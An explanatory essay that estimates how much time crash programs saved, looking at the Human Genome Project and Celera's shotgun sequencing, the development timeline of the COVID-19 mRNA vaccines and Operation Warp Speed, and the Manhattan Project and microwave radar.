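DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, usually written as the letters A, C, G and T. Sequencing a genome means finding the order of its letters, and the human genome has about 3 billion of them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy (DOE) ran the American part of the project. In their joint plan, NIH and DOE (1990) expected to spend about $200 million a year for about 15 years, or $3 billion in all.

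By October 1998, eight years into the plan, laboratories around the world had finished 180 million letters, or 6 percent of the genome. They could finish about 90 million a year, so the rest would have taken about 30 years at that pace.

The slow start was partly deliberate. According to *Human Genome Research*, scientists could have done the whole project with the technology of the early 1990s, but it would have taken too much money and time. They spent the early years trying to make mapping and sequencing 10 to 20 times more efficient. They also mapped landmarks along the chromosomes and practiced on smaller genomes, such as that of yeast. According to *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the project's data sharing, the first large pilot projects in human sequencing that NIH funded were meant to complete only about 3 percent of the genome before more laboratories joined. The 6 percent therefore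 understates how much of the preparation was complete.

### Two ways to assemble a genome

The standard sequencing reaction reads only 500 to 750 letters at a time. In shotgun sequencing, scientists therefore break DNA into small random fragments, read them, and use a computer to join the reads that overlap. Repeats, which are stretches of letters that can occur in many places in the genome, make this difficult because the computer may join two reads that belong far apart.

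The public project limited this problem by mapping first. Its scientists cut the genome into overlapping pieces of about 170,000 letters, grew copies of each piece in bacteria, and used the landmarks to work out where each piece belonged. Then they broke up one piece at a time, read the fragments and assembled them by computer. Repeats elsewhere in the genome could not cause errors at this step, because all the fragments came from the same piece. Finally, they joined neighboring pieces and filled the gaps.

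The alternative was to skip the map and break up the whole genome at once. Scientists would read both ends of fragments of known length, such as 2,000 or 10,000 letters, and a computer would join overlapping reads into continuous stretches. If a fragment's two ends lay in different stretches, the computer could put those stretches in order and estimate the gap between them. Scientists would still have to match the assembled parts to the chromosomes.

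Either way, they have to read each part of the genome several times, because random reads leave gaps. If c is the average number of times the reads cover each letter, then:

share of letters missed ≈ e^−c

Reading enough to cover the genome twice misses about 14 percent of it, and covering it five times misses about 0.7 percent.

Whole-genome shotgun sequencing also needed software that did not exist when the project began. Scientists considered the method for the smallpox virus in 1991 and rejected it for that reason. It worked in 1995 on a bacterium with 1.8 million letters of DNA, but a 1997 proposal to use it on the human genome was poorly received. Critics feared the result would be costly to finish and thought the method would save little, since mapping and preparing the pieces accounted for only about a tenth of the cost of sequencing.

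### The machine of 1998

Modern sequencing dates from 1977, when the British biochemist Frederick Sanger published a way to copy DNA so that the copies stop at different letters. Sorting the copies by length reveals the order of the letters. In 1986 researchers labeled each letter with a different colored dye that a computer could read, and in 1987 Applied Biosystems had an automated machine. The machine sorted the copies in a flat slab of gel, but technicians had to load the samples by hand.

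In early 1998 the same business, by then called PE Biosystems, developed a machine that automatically loaded the copies into thin tubes, called capillaries, and sorted them there. Venter, Adams and colleagues report in *The Sequence of the Human Genome* that it needed only about 15 minutes of a technician's time a day. The machine also ended a common error of the older machines, in which the computer assigned a result to the wrong sample.

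In May 1998, the manufacturer and a team of scientists under the geneticist Craig Venter founded a company, Celera, to sequence the whole human genome with this machine by the shotgun method. About 65 production workers ran its sequencing line, which averaged 52 million usable letters a day while it worked on the human genome. At that rate, they could read 3 billion letters, roughly the length of the genome, in about two months.

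Celera had no lasting advantage in equipment, because the public laboratories bought the same machine. In the 2000 budget year, those laboratories read 1,000 letters of DNA a second around the clock, or 86 million a day. This figure includes unreliable letters that Celera's average leaves out, so the gap between the two rates may have been smaller than it appears.

### The race

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
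| October 1990 | The public project officially begins |
| May 1998 | Venter and the machine's manufacturer found Celera |
| October 1998 | The public project moves its finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and plans a working draft for 2001 |
| March 1999 | It moves the draft forward to spring 2000 |
| September 1999 | Celera starts sequencing human DNA |
| June 2000 | Both sides announce drafts at the White House |
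| February 2001 | Both sides publish their drafts |
| April 2003 | The public project declares the sequence complete |
| 2022 | Researchers fill the remaining gaps in every chromosome except Y |

The public laboratories sped up greatly during the race. They passed one billion letters in about November 1999, and NHGRI, the NIH institute in charge of the project, announced two billion in March 2000. Most of these letters were in draft form, with gaps and errors. The Human Genome Project (2000) put the cost of the working draft at about $250 million worldwide.

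Celera's founding probably encouraged the public project to aim for a draft. *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* reports that the project responded by asking for more money and prioritizing a rough version. In March 1999 NHGRI awarded $81.6 million to three American laboratories to speed up the work, as Seachrist reported at the time.

Human Genome Project planners credited the 2003 date to better technology, experience from the pilot projects and help from other countries. When the draft date moved up in 1999, the project's leaders credited the efficient pilot phase, but some researchers thought the race had more to do with it, according to the Progress Educational Trust. Both sides may be right. The pilots had begun in 1996, so some expansion was coming anyway, but the leaders also had a reason not to credit a rival.

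The race sped up the finished sequence less than the draft. The draft was useful to anyone looking for a gene, but the public project still needed almost three years after June 2000 to close gaps and correct errors. This work was much less automated than routine sequencing.

### Did Celera do it alone?

Celera had planned to cover the genome ten times with its own reads. It stopped at about five, partly because trials on the fruit fly had shown that fewer than ten could be enough and partly because it could download the public project's data. At Celera's average pace, the remaining five would have taken about nine more months.

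In 2002 three leaders of the public project, Waterston, Lander and Sulston, disputed in *On the sequencing of the human genome* whether Celera had produced a genome sequence of its own. They objected to how Celera had added the public data. Celera had cut the public sequence into 550-letter pieces, each overlapping the next by half, so the pieces covered that sequence twice without a gap. Random reads of the same total length would have missed about 14 percent of it.

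They tested how much this mattered on the finished sequence of chromosome 22. A computer rebuilt the chromosome from evenly spaced pieces, with half of it in unbroken stretches of at least 421,000 letters. That figure was only 11,000 with random reads covering the chromosome five times. They concluded that Celera's computer could have recovered most of the public sequence from the pieces, so Celera's paper was not a real test of the whole-genome method. Celera had also used the public maps to place its results on the chromosomes.

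Myers, Sutton and colleagues replied for Celera in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome* that chromosome 22 was too easy a test. It is only 1 percent of the genome, and its sequence was already finished, while most of the public data consisted of short stretches with errors. They cut up all the public data in the same way as in the chromosome 22 test and allowed for errors when matching overlaps. Half of the resulting sequence was in stretches shorter than 6,800 letters. They argued that Celera's own paired reads had put the stretches in order, though they admitted that neither of Celera's two assemblies was a "pure" use of the method.

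A later test supports Celera's method, although the critics were right that the 2001 paper could not show what Celera's data would have produced alone. In December 2001 Celera assembled its own reads again, adding only some public reads from the ends of large pieces. Istrail, Sutton and colleagues, in *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies*, compared this version with the nearly complete public sequence of 2003. It contained about 93 percent of that sequence, and 97 percent of the order and orientation agreed. The public method had done better with repeats. Many of the researchers had worked for Celera, but the public sequence gave them an independent standard.

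Celera probably could have produced a good draft alone, but not as soon. We can't infer from its nine months of sequencing how fast one company could have worked without a public project to borrow from.

### The price of Celera's property rights

Celera's licensing also slowed some later research. Anyone who wanted to use Celera's version of a gene commercially had to negotiate a license until the public project had sequenced the same gene. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied how Celera's rights affected later work on 1,682 genes, about 6 percent of the total. Those rights lasted at most two years, because the public project had sequenced all the genes by 2003.

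The economist Heidi Williams first compared Celera's genes with others that became available in 2001. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a trait or disease, compared with 2.1 for each of the others. About 3 percent of the Celera genes had a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 percent of the others. But the public laboratories had targeted some medically important genes first, so Celera's genes may have been less promising to begin with.

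She dealt with this in two ways. First, she followed the same genes over time and found that research on them rose when Celera's rights ended. Second, she compared the 1,047 Celera genes that the public project sequenced in 2002 with the 635 it sequenced in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which group a gene fell into, so the two groups were probably similar. For years afterward, scientists knew less about the genes that had stayed under Celera's control for the extra year.

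Williams estimates that Celera's rights reduced later research and products by 20 to 30 percent for the affected genes. She does not conclude that Celera's entry was harmful. If the race made the other 94 percent of genes available sooner, the gain could easily have been larger than the loss.

### Weighing the three explanations

Comparing the DOE figures for October 1998 with those for the end of the project gives a rough idea of how much of the speedup came from spending more and how much from cheaper sequencing. The last row and the last column are calculated.

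| | October 1998 | By 2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished letters a year | 90 million | more than 1,400 million | about 16 times |
| Cost per finished letter | about $0.50 | less than $0.09 | about a sixth |
| Cost of a year at full capacity | $45 million | about $126 million | about 3 times |

Sequencing capacity grew 16-fold, while the cost of using it grew about threefold. If costs had stayed at 50 cents a letter, $126 million a year would have bought only 250 million letters, and the remaining 94 percent of the genome would have taken 11 years instead of two. Cheaper sequencing therefore contributed more than higher spending. Costs fell partly because of the new machine, but the laboratories also automated other steps, gained experience and bought supplies in larger quantities. Some of those savings were possible only because the project had grown.

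The planners underestimated how much sequencing would improve. In 1998, when they already knew about capillary machines, they hoped to reach 500 million letters a year at 25 cents each by 2003. The laboratories reached nearly three times that capacity at about a third of the cost.

More money could have replaced better machines to some extent, because sequencing is easy to divide among many laboratories. At 50 cents a letter, the 2.8 billion letters that remained in October 1998 would have cost about $1.4 billion, far less than the Manhattan Project cost even before adjusting for inflation. But finishing them in two years with the old methods would have required about 16 times as many machines and trained workers, and recruiting and training the workers would have taken time. Capillary machines allowed a laboratory to sequence far more each year with the staff it had.

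Those machines came 21 years after Sanger's method and 11 years after the first automated sequencer. The genome project helped create a market for them. A larger budget in 1990 might have brought them sooner, but nobody can say by how much.

Researchers needed a later generation of machines to sequence some parts of the genome. *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003*, a comment published in 1998, correctly predicted that the project would not finish the highly repetitive regions around the centers of the chromosomes by 2003, because scientists could not reliably copy and sequence them with existing technology. Reading these regions more often with the machines of 1998 would not have helped, because researchers can't tell where a read of a few hundred letters belongs in a much longer repeat. Researchers filled these gaps in 2022 with machines that could read many thousands of letters at a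 time.

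## Which parts of COVID-19 vaccine development could be shortened?

Developers shortened the design of the vaccines, the paperwork, the gaps between trial phases and the wait for factories. They couldn't shorten the time the body takes to respond to a vaccine, and they had to wait for enough volunteers to catch COVID-19. American regulators also chose to ask for about two months of safety data.

### From sequence to authorization

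The first two COVID-19 vaccines authorized in the United States, one from Moderna and the other from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech, use messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. The mRNA in these vaccines causes cells to make the spike protein found on the surface of the virus, and the immune system learns to attack it. New vaccines normally go through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in a small group, phase 2 does the same in a larger group, and phase 3 compares the vaccine with a placebo in thousands of people.

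| Event (2020) | Moderna | Pfizer-BioNTech |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese scientists publish the viral sequence | 11 January | 11 January |
| Final design | 13 January | Late July, from four candidates |
| First clinical batch finished | 7 February | |
| First phase 1 dose | 16 March | 23 April |
| First phase 2 dose | 29 May | 27 July, combined with phase 3 |
| First phase 3 dose | 27 July | 27 July |
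| End of enrollment | 23 October | 14 November |
| First interim result | 16 November | 9 November |
| Application to US regulators | 30 November | 20 November |
| US emergency authorization | 18 December | 11 December |

The next table gives the length of each interval in days.

| Interval | Moderna | Pfizer-BioNTech | What filled it | Shortened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence to first human dose | 65 | 103 | Design, first batch, quality tests, permission | Yes |
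| First human dose to phase 3 | 133 | 95 | Immune response, choice of dose, trial preparation | Partly |
| Start of phase 3 to first result | 112 | 105 | Recruitment, two doses, waiting for infections | Very little |
| First result to application | 14 | 11 | Safety follow-up | No |
| Application to authorization | 18 | 21 | Regulators' review | Yes |
| Total | 342 | 335 | | |

Moderna and its partners at NIH spent only two of the 65 days between the virus's genetic sequence appearing and the first volunteer receiving a dose on designing the vaccine, according to Moderna's *63 days from sequence selection to Phase 1 study dosing*. Making the first batch took 25 days, and testing it took another 17. Moderna then shipped the batch to NIH, and dosing began three weeks later.

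Moderna gave its first human dose 38 days before Pfizer and BioNTech, but both vaccines entered phase 3 on the same day, partly because Pfizer and BioNTech combined phases 2 and 3. Moderna took 133 days to get from its first dose to phase 3. Volunteers needed about six weeks of that to receive two doses and develop a measurable immune response. The other three months or so went to choosing a dose, running phase 2 and preparing a trial of 30,000 people, and some of that time could probably have been saved.

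### Why the design took two days

Researchers had solved the hardest design problems before the pandemic. The immune system reacts against unmodified mRNA, so for years mRNA was of little use as a drug. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania reported that changing one of its building blocks, uridine, let it enter cells without being rejected. Other researchers developed tiny fat particles that protect the fragile mRNA and carry it into cells.

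The spike protein changes shape when the virus fuses with a cell, and a vaccine works better if it exposes the immune system to the shape the protein has before fusion. While studying MERS, a related coronavirus, researchers at NIH and elsewhere had found that replacing two amino acids holds the spike in that shape. Within a day of seeing the new virus's sequence, they made the same two changes to it.

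NIH and Moderna had also been planning a speed test. According to Boston Magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna's Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine*, Barney Graham of NIH wanted to know how quickly they could respond to a new virus, and Moderna agreed to begin a practice run as soon as someone posted the virus's sequence. Moderna's previous record was ten months, for a Zika vaccine.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that a lack of resources, rather than of science, delayed mRNA vaccines. NIH and other funders turned down Karikó and Weissman's proposals, and the failure of earlier DNA vaccines discouraged investors. The institute's main evidence is that developers quickly solved the remaining problems once they had funding in 2020.

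That evidence is weaker than it looks, because by 2020 researchers also had the fat particles and the stabilized spike, neither of which existed in usable form in 2005. Better funding might have produced these sooner too, but nobody can say by how many years. The modification may have been essential. The German company CureVac tested a COVID-19 vaccine made of unmodified mRNA and in 2021 reported an efficacy of only 48 percent, although the dose was low and newer variants of the virus were circulating.

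The COVID-19 vaccines took 15 years to develop if counted from 2005, and the crash program covered only the last year. Penicillin similarly progressed slowly for a decade before three years of rapid development.

### What developers did at the same time

Much of the time saved came from overlapping stages of development. Moderna finished its first clinical batch before it knew whether the vaccine worked in animals. Researchers had the first evidence of an immune response in mice 37 days after the virus's sequence appeared, according to Columbia University's *Kizzmekia Corbett* (2020), and by then the batch was already in quality testing.

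The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, sent a questionnaire to all six companies in the American vaccine program. Its report, *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), found that some companies ran animal studies alongside human trials or relied on safety data from other vaccines of the same type. They also combined trial phases. But no company skipped the first small human trials, and all collected early safety and antibody data before giving their vaccines to thousands of people.

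Regulators also worked faster. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes vaccines in the United States, reviewed data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete file. *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations* (D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues) reports that in one case the agency produced formal guidance in two weeks, which typically takes a year. Officials prepared phase 3 sites while companies were still applying to begin phase 1.

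### How infections set the date of the result

To find out whether a vaccine prevents disease, investigators give half the volunteers a placebo and count the cases in each group. With groups of equal size:

efficacy = 1 − cases in the vaccine group / cases in the placebo group

Moderna's trial had 11 cases in the vaccine group and 185 in the placebo group, for an efficacy of 94 percent. According to the review *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic*, the Pfizer-BioNTech trial had 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, for an efficacy of 95 percent.

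Investigators couldn't deliberately infect anyone, so the time to a result depended on the epidemic and the size of the trial:

weeks needed = cases needed / (people per group × weekly case rate × (2 − efficacy))

The weekly case rate is the share of unvaccinated people who fall ill each week. The last factor accounts for cases in the vaccine group as well as the placebo group. If the vaccine is 95 percent effective, the vaccine group has 5 percent as many cases as the placebo group, so the factor is 1.05. Both trials planned their final analysis at roughly 150 to 165 cases, and the table uses 150.

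| People in the trial | Weekly case rate | Weeks to 150 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.5 |
| 60,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 4.8 |
| 30,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 4.8 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 95 |

The first three rows are close to what happened. In Moderna's placebo group, 185 of about 14,000 people fell ill over roughly two months, or between one and two per 1,000 each week. The last row shows how much the trials' speed depended on a severe epidemic. If the virus had been under control where the volunteers lived, the same trial could have taken almost two years.

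*Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines* notes that Pfizer and BioNTech first planned a trial of 30,000 people and later raised the number to 44,000. However, each doubling of a trial's size saves half as much time as the one before, and adding volunteers can't shorten the wait before cases start to count. Moderna gave its doses 28 days apart and counted cases only from 14 days after the second, so even the first volunteer couldn't add to the count for six weeks. Pfizer and BioNTech gave their doses 21 days apart and counted cases from 7 days after the second, so their wait was four weeks.

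The immune response accounts for part of this delay. *COVID-19*, a review of the vaccine trials, reports that Pfizer's vaccine and placebo groups had the same number of cases until day 10. The vaccine gave about 50 percent protection two weeks after the first injection, and almost nobody in the vaccine group fell ill after the second. The companies' choices of three and four weeks between doses suggest that they had some freedom over the interval, but the body needed at least ten days to respond.

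### How much evidence was enough?

The number of cases required before looking at the trial results was a choice. Pfizer and BioNTech had planned to look after 32 cases, but they dropped this plan in late October after talking with the FDA. They left new test samples in storage until the two sides had agreed on a larger number. When they tested the samples, they had 94 cases.

Thirty-two cases would have been enough to show that a vaccine this effective worked. If a vaccine does nothing, each case is equally likely to come from either group, and the chance that two or fewer of 32 come from the vaccine group is about one in eight million. But nobody knew in advance that the vaccines would be so effective, and a moderately effective one would have needed many more cases. More cases also help investigators judge whether a vaccine prevents severe disease and protects older people.

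Waiting longer would have changed the estimate of efficacy very little. By the end of the placebo comparison in Moderna's trial, there had been 744 COVID-19 cases in the placebo group and 55 in the vaccine group, according to *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure*. That is about four times as many cases as in the original analysis, but the estimated efficacy fell only from 94 to 93 percent.

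An earlier result might not have brought an earlier authorization, because the companies were also waiting for safety data. In October the FDA asked for a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose, so at least half the participants had to be observed for that long. Regulators chose two months because harmful reactions to vaccines usually begin within six weeks. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine* (Polack, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) reported a median follow-up of two months for Pfizer's trial and found the vaccine about as safe as other viral vaccines.

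If every volunteer in Pfizer's trial had received a first dose on 27 July, they would have had the second on 17 August and completed the required two months of follow-up on 17 October. Pfizer applied about five weeks later, on 20 November, mostly because of the time it took to recruit people. At one case per 1,000 people a week, the trial would also have had more than 150 cases by mid-October.

Faster recruitment could have saved up to five weeks, and more money and staff could have helped speed it up. Moderna slowed its recruitment in September to enroll more people from minority groups, who were at greater risk from COVID-19. That made the results more useful but probably delayed them.

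A longer follow-up would not have caught every side effect. If none of 21,700 vaccinated people has a particular reaction, researchers can rule out only rates above about 1 in 7,000, with 95 percent confidence. In 2021 health agencies found that mRNA vaccines occasionally cause inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men. They found it because millions of people had received the vaccines. Observing the original volunteers for another year would probably not have revealed it.

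Skipping the large trial would have been dangerous. Merck's experimental HIV vaccine did well in monkeys, but in 2007 a human trial showed it didn't work, and some evidence suggested it made infection more likely. In the 1960s, a vaccine against another respiratory virus made the disease worse in some children. Researchers therefore had good reason to check that a COVID-19 vaccine did not do the same.

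Early authorization also let volunteers in the placebo groups ask for the vaccine. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* points out that this made a long-term comparison with the vaccinated groups impossible.

### Six vaccines and $18 billion

Operation Warp Speed began in May 2020, two months after Moderna's first human dose, so it doesn't explain the speed of the work before then. Its main contributions were large trials, the development of several vaccines at once, and factories that companies started equipping before they had trial results.

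The program supported six vaccines of three types. Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech used mRNA, Janssen and AstraZeneca used a harmless virus to carry a gene into cells, and Novavax and Sanofi used a protein made in a factory. Pfizer refused money for development but accepted an advance order.

Using different types of vaccine mattered because vaccines of the same type may fail for the same reason. D'Souza and colleagues estimate that in 2020 the four candidates most likely to succeed each had a 28.8 percent chance. If their failures were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.712^4, or 74.3 percent. But three of the four used inactivated virus, and allowing for shared failures lowers the estimate to 63.1 percent. Replacing one of those three with an mRNA vaccine raises it to 65.8 percent, even though the mRNA vaccine had only a 21.6 percent chance of success.

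Supporting several types of vaccine probably saved time too. Janssen's vaccine was the third to receive US authorization, on 27 February 2021, eleven weeks after Pfizer's. If the government had supported only older methods because mRNA was unproven, Americans might have waited until then for their first vaccine. AstraZeneca's and Sanofi's vaccines never received US authorization, so some of the money the government spent on them went to backups it didn't need.

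The government covered companies' costs in advance and also promised to buy doses if a vaccine succeeded. D'Souza and colleagues explain why promises alone would be expensive. Suppose two companies must each spend $1 billion, one with a 50 percent chance of success and the other with a 10 percent chance. The second will take part only if success pays at least $10 billion. If the government offers both that price, it can expect to pay $6 billion, whereas covering both companies' costs would take $2 billion. But a company whose costs are already covered has less reason to finish, so it makes sense to combine the two methods.

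Congressional researchers put the program's budget at $18 billion, while some officials who worked on it say $26 billion to $30 billion. In one model, early investment in factories is worth $390 billion to the United States if it made the program's capacity available three months sooner. The three months are an assumption, but even a tenth of the estimated benefit would have covered the higher cost.

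### Why there were too few doses

At-risk investment allowed the first Americans outside the trials to be vaccinated on 14 December 2020, three days after the first authorization. Penicillin producers had waited for more proof before building plants, and the vaccine program avoided most of that delay. Production still limited the supply of vaccine. Operation Warp Speed had aimed for 300 million doses, with the first ready by January 2021. By 31 January, the companies had released 63.7 million, enough to give two doses to about a tenth of the population.

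By then Moderna and Pfizer had contracts to supply a combined 200 million doses by the end of March, according to GAO. (D'Souza and colleagues give that figure for each company.) The 63.7 million doses were about 32 percent of GAO's total, with two months left.

GAO describes three obstacles to manufacturing. Few factories could make the vaccines, and the Army Corps of Engineers had to oversee construction to enlarge some of them. Supplies were short because companies worldwide wanted the same materials. One factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that used to ship within a week. Skilled workers were also scarce, so the government sped up visas for foreign technicians and planned to lend 16 military staff to two factories for quality control.

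More money in early 2020 could have eased some of these shortages. According to the model behind the $390 billion estimate, the best investment would have bought about twice as much capacity. By January 2021, money alone could no longer have helped much, because new equipment and trained staff would have taken months to arrive. Production now limited how fast the public could be vaccinated, so a faster trial would have helped only those who received the first doses.

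### Could volunteers have been infected on purpose?

In a human challenge trial, researchers vaccinate some volunteers and then deliberately expose every volunteer to the virus, so they don't have to wait for natural infections. In March 2020 the bioethicist Nir Eyal and two colleagues proposed such trials for COVID-19 vaccines, and tens of thousands of people later offered to take part.

Suppose researchers vaccinate half of 100 volunteers, then expose all of them to the virus, and half of the unvaccinated group becomes infected. That gives about 25 infections in the unvaccinated group and one or two in the vaccinated group if the vaccine is 95 percent effective. On Moderna's schedule, the trial would take about eight weeks, with six for vaccination and about two more to see who became infected. The real trials took 15 or 16 weeks to produce a first result.

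Supporters of challenge trials argued that young, healthy volunteers faced a small risk, comparable to that of donating a kidney, and that even a few weeks' delay would cause many deaths. The FDA had already approved a cholera vaccine in 2016 partly on the basis of a challenge trial.

Opponents replied that doctors can cure cholera but had no reliable treatment for COVID-19 in 2020. Nobody knew the long-term effects of infection, so researchers could not tell volunteers how much risk they were taking. The trials would also have excluded older people, who most needed protection, and a vaccine that prevented mild illness in 25-year-olds might not have prevented severe illness in 80-year-olds. A volunteer's death could have damaged trust in all the vaccines.

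I think the practical objection is stronger than it first appears, because researchers would have had to prepare the virus under strict conditions and find a suitable dose before testing any vaccine.

The British government funded a challenge study in October 2020, and researchers in London exposed the first volunteers to the virus in March 2021. The study gave 36 young adults a small dose of the virus but did not test a vaccine. About half of them became infected, and none became seriously ill.

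Even with a challenge trial, the safety rule would still have required companies to vaccinate thousands of people and observe them for two months, so an efficacy result in September might not have brought authorization before November. The result would have helped more if regulators had used it to offer the vaccine earlier to people at high risk, or if governments had used it to decide which factories to expand.

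### Could the next vaccine take 100 days?

In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. CEPI, a foundation that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, leads much of the vaccine work. For comparison, the first COVID-19 vaccine to complete a large trial received British authorization 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published.

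A new two-dose vaccine could not meet the 100-day target with the evidence that the FDA required in 2020. Three weeks between doses and two months of follow-up take 82 days, even if every volunteer starts on the same day. That leaves 18 days for design, manufacture, early trials and review, and the review took 21 days for Pfizer's vaccine.

CEPI therefore wants to do more of the work before an outbreak. Its plan includes prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause a pandemic, and trial networks and factories that are ready to start. Researchers would also look for early signs of protection, such as antibody levels, that could be used instead of infection counts. Regulators would have to decide how far to trust such signs for a virus nobody had studied before.

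Computers may help most with this advance work. In CIDRAP News' *Artificial intelligence could usher in a new era of vaccine development*, the immunologist Lbachir BenMohamed says his team took about four years to develop a vaccine against a broad range of coronaviruses, and estimates that it would have taken three times as long without machine learning. The vaccine has not yet been shown to work in people.

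Two outbreaks in Uganda show how much time preparation can save. In September 2022, Uganda declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola with no approved vaccine. The first trial vaccine doses arrived 79 days later, after the last patient had fallen ill, so the planned trial could not begin. Researchers then kept doses and a trial plan ready for the next outbreak. Uganda declared one on 30 January 2025, and researchers started vaccinating patients' contacts four days later.

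The trial started quickly, but the whole outbreak had only 14 confirmed or probable cases, far too few to measure how well the vaccine worked. Health workers may have to run the same trial through several outbreaks to collect enough cases. They cannot run a challenge trial, which would deliberately infect volunteers, because the virus kills so many of the people it infects.

The United States has meanwhile cut back its preparations. In May 2025 the government canceled Moderna's contract to develop vaccines against pandemic influenza, and in August it began winding down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against infections of the upper airways, such as COVID-19 and influenza. Many vaccine researchers objected that the vaccines had prevented much severe illness and death, and that no other method can produce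 a vaccine as quickly. Developers can make a first batch of an mRNA vaccine in weeks, while preparing the cells and purified protein for a protein vaccine typically takes more than a year.

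## How much time did crash programs save?

Successful crash programs probably saved between a few months and about ten years each. These estimates are rough because nobody can observe how long the work would have taken without the program.

The counterfactual speed-up is how much sooner a result came than it would have come without the crash program. We can give it in years or as a ratio:

speed-up = (actual duration + time saved) / actual duration

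The date we start counting from changes a program's speed-up ratio but not the number of years it saved. Suppose a program takes two years to do work that would otherwise have taken six. It saves four years, and its speed-up is 6/2, or 3. If we also count eight years of earlier research, the speed-up falls to 14/10, or 1.4, although the program still saved four years.

### Four ways to estimate it

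| Compare the program with | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| Its own plan | The planners already assumed that the program would exist |
| Rival programs | Rivals copy each other and have different resources |
| The usual time for such work | Ordinary projects often stand idle, and they may be easier or harder |
| Fields that received less money, using statistics | Sponsors may pick fields that were about to advance anyway |

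Comparing a program with its own plan is the least useful way to measure the time saved, because it mainly tests the planners' forecasts. Bush's 1942 forecast for the atomic bomb was off by about two weeks, so by that standard the Manhattan Project saved no time. The British scientists who judged a bomb feasible in July 1941 thought it might take as little as two years, and by that forecast the project would be slow. The Human Genome Project took 12.5 years instead of the planned 15, a speed-up of 1.2 times, but its planners had already assumed that machines would improve.

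### The atomic bomb and its rivals

| Country | Start of full effort | First test | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | December 1941 | July 1945 | 3 years 7 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 5 years 9 months |
| Germany | Never | None | |

Germany had a head start, because chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938. But in 1942 its leaders decided against a full-scale program. Armaments minister Albert Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the labor and raw materials for other weapons. German physicists had also wrongly concluded that graphite would not work in a reactor, so they relied on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies sabotaged. When the war ended, they still had not produced a chain reaction,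 which Fermi's group had done in December 1942.

Britain led the field in 1941 but lacked the industry to build a bomb quickly during the war. Officials estimated that a plutonium reactor would take up to five years to build and that the project would need 20,000 workers and 500,000 tons of steel. Britain joined the American project in 1943, then resumed its own after Congress ended the cooperation in 1946. Several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, so Britain spent the years after 1947 mostly building reactors and making plutonium.

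The Soviet Union started a small atomic bomb project in 1942 and made it urgent only after Hiroshima. The project's greatest difficulty was uranium. The country had little ore of its own and relied heavily on mines in East Germany, and its factories struggled to make pure enough uranium metal and graphite. The first large Soviet reactor started in mid-1948.

Soviet spies had supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and Stalin's officials had the scientists copy it. The historian David Holloway estimated that this help saved about two or three years, because the Soviet Union could have tested a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it. Soviet scientists tested an improved design of their own in September 1951, which supports his estimate. Even with the American design, the Soviet program took five months longer than the American one, because it still had to obtain its own uranium.

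Without the Manhattan Project, the world might have waited longer for a bomb than the gap between the American and Soviet tests, which was four years, or six to seven on Holloway's dates. The American program influenced the Soviet one. Without Hiroshima, Stalin would have had less reason to hurry and no proof that a bomb worked.

Some writers think the Manhattan Project brought the bomb forward by about a decade, because the United States would have been unlikely to spend so much on it in peacetime. This is possible, but every government would have had to hold back for ten years after scientists openly published the discovery of fission. At the other extreme, Britain might have gone ahead alone in 1942 and finished in five years, which would have delayed the first bomb by only two years. An estimate of two to ten years seems reasonable, with four to seven more likely than either extreme.

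### Microwave radar

The cavity magnetron, the invention behind microwave radar, would probably have appeared at about the same time without any crash program. Soviet engineers built one in the late 1930s, and Japanese engineers had one in 1939. Neither group knew of the British work, and the British did not know of theirs.

Several countries also turned the magnetron into usable radar. Britain had a microwave set at sea in the spring of 1941, about a year before the US Navy. Japan tried one on a battleship in 1942, though its sets were unreliable for a long time. German engineers examined a magnetron from a British bomber shot down in February 1943, but their own microwave sets for night fighters didn't reach service until early 1945. These countries were all at war, so the comparison can't show how long microwave radar would have taken in peacetime.

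Earlier work on radar gives a better idea of how long development usually took. The US Navy's researchers first detected an aircraft with radio pulses in December 1934, and the Navy had production sets on ships in mid-1940, five and a half years later. Britain, which was more worried about air attack, took about three years and seven months to get from its first experiment to a working chain of coastal stations.

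MIT's laboratory got its first ground radar sets into combat in 24 months and the SCR-584 in 39. Compared with the earlier radars, that saved between four months and three and a half years. The true saving may be smaller, because the laboratory's engineers could learn from the earlier sets.

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, quote a much bolder claim from MIT's 1946 account, that five years of work had advanced the field by 25 years, a fivefold speed-up. The claim refers to the whole field, and the laboratory did develop more than a hundred systems. But MIT was praising its own work, and nobody can check what the field would have looked like in 1965 without that work.

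### COVID-19 vaccines

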